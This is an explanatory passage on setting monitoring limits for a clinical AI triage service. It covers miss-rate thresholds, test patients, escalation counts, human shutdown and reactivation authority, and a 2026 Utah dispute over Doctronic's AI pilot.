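*Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt and retire clinical AI in practice. A service therefore has to set its own limits, and it should do so before opening, when nobody yet has a reason to defend poor results.

Suppose the example service accepts a miss rate of 1%, or about three of its 300 emergencies a week. If it acts at eight misses in one week, chance alone will trigger the limit about once in 84 weeks. If the true rate rises to 5%, the limit will catch it in the first week 98% of the time. But linked records arrive late, so the service also needs signals that work within minutes or hours:

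- **Test patients.** A simulated patient reports chest pressure every ten minutes, on a marked line that can't send an ambulance. If the AI fails to escalate two in a row, it takes no new patients.
- **A broken fixed rule.** If a real patient reports a red flag and no alert goes out, the AI stops at once. One case is enough, because the rule should never fail.
- **Too few escalations.** On an average day, the AI escalates about 249 of 1,430 contacts. Chance would hardly ever bring that below 205, so a lower figure calls for an investigation the same day. Real services should adjust this for weekends and holidays.
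- **Unaccepted alerts.** If several alerts in a day pass the two-minute mark, the service brings in staff or limits the number of chats.

Patients have to wait for a human when the AI is off, so for problems that develop slowly, such as a rising miss rate, the service can first take away the AI's permission to close cases and still let it call for help. The shift lead should be able to switch the AI off at any hour without anyone else's approval. Turning it back on should require the medical director's approval and a passed retest. Rehman and colleagues would also give representatives of the patients' communities formal authority to trigger a pause.

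A dispute in Utah shows why the limits should be in writing. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board asked for the immediate suspension of Doctronic's pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) explains that the state refused because physicians were still reviewing every renewal. The state kept the power to change or cancel the pilot if the AI missed its safety benchmarks. The board objected to the idea of the pilot as much as to its results, and no benchmark could have resolved the first objection. But once an AI treats patients without review, both sides need to know in advance the numerical threshold at which the pilot would end.
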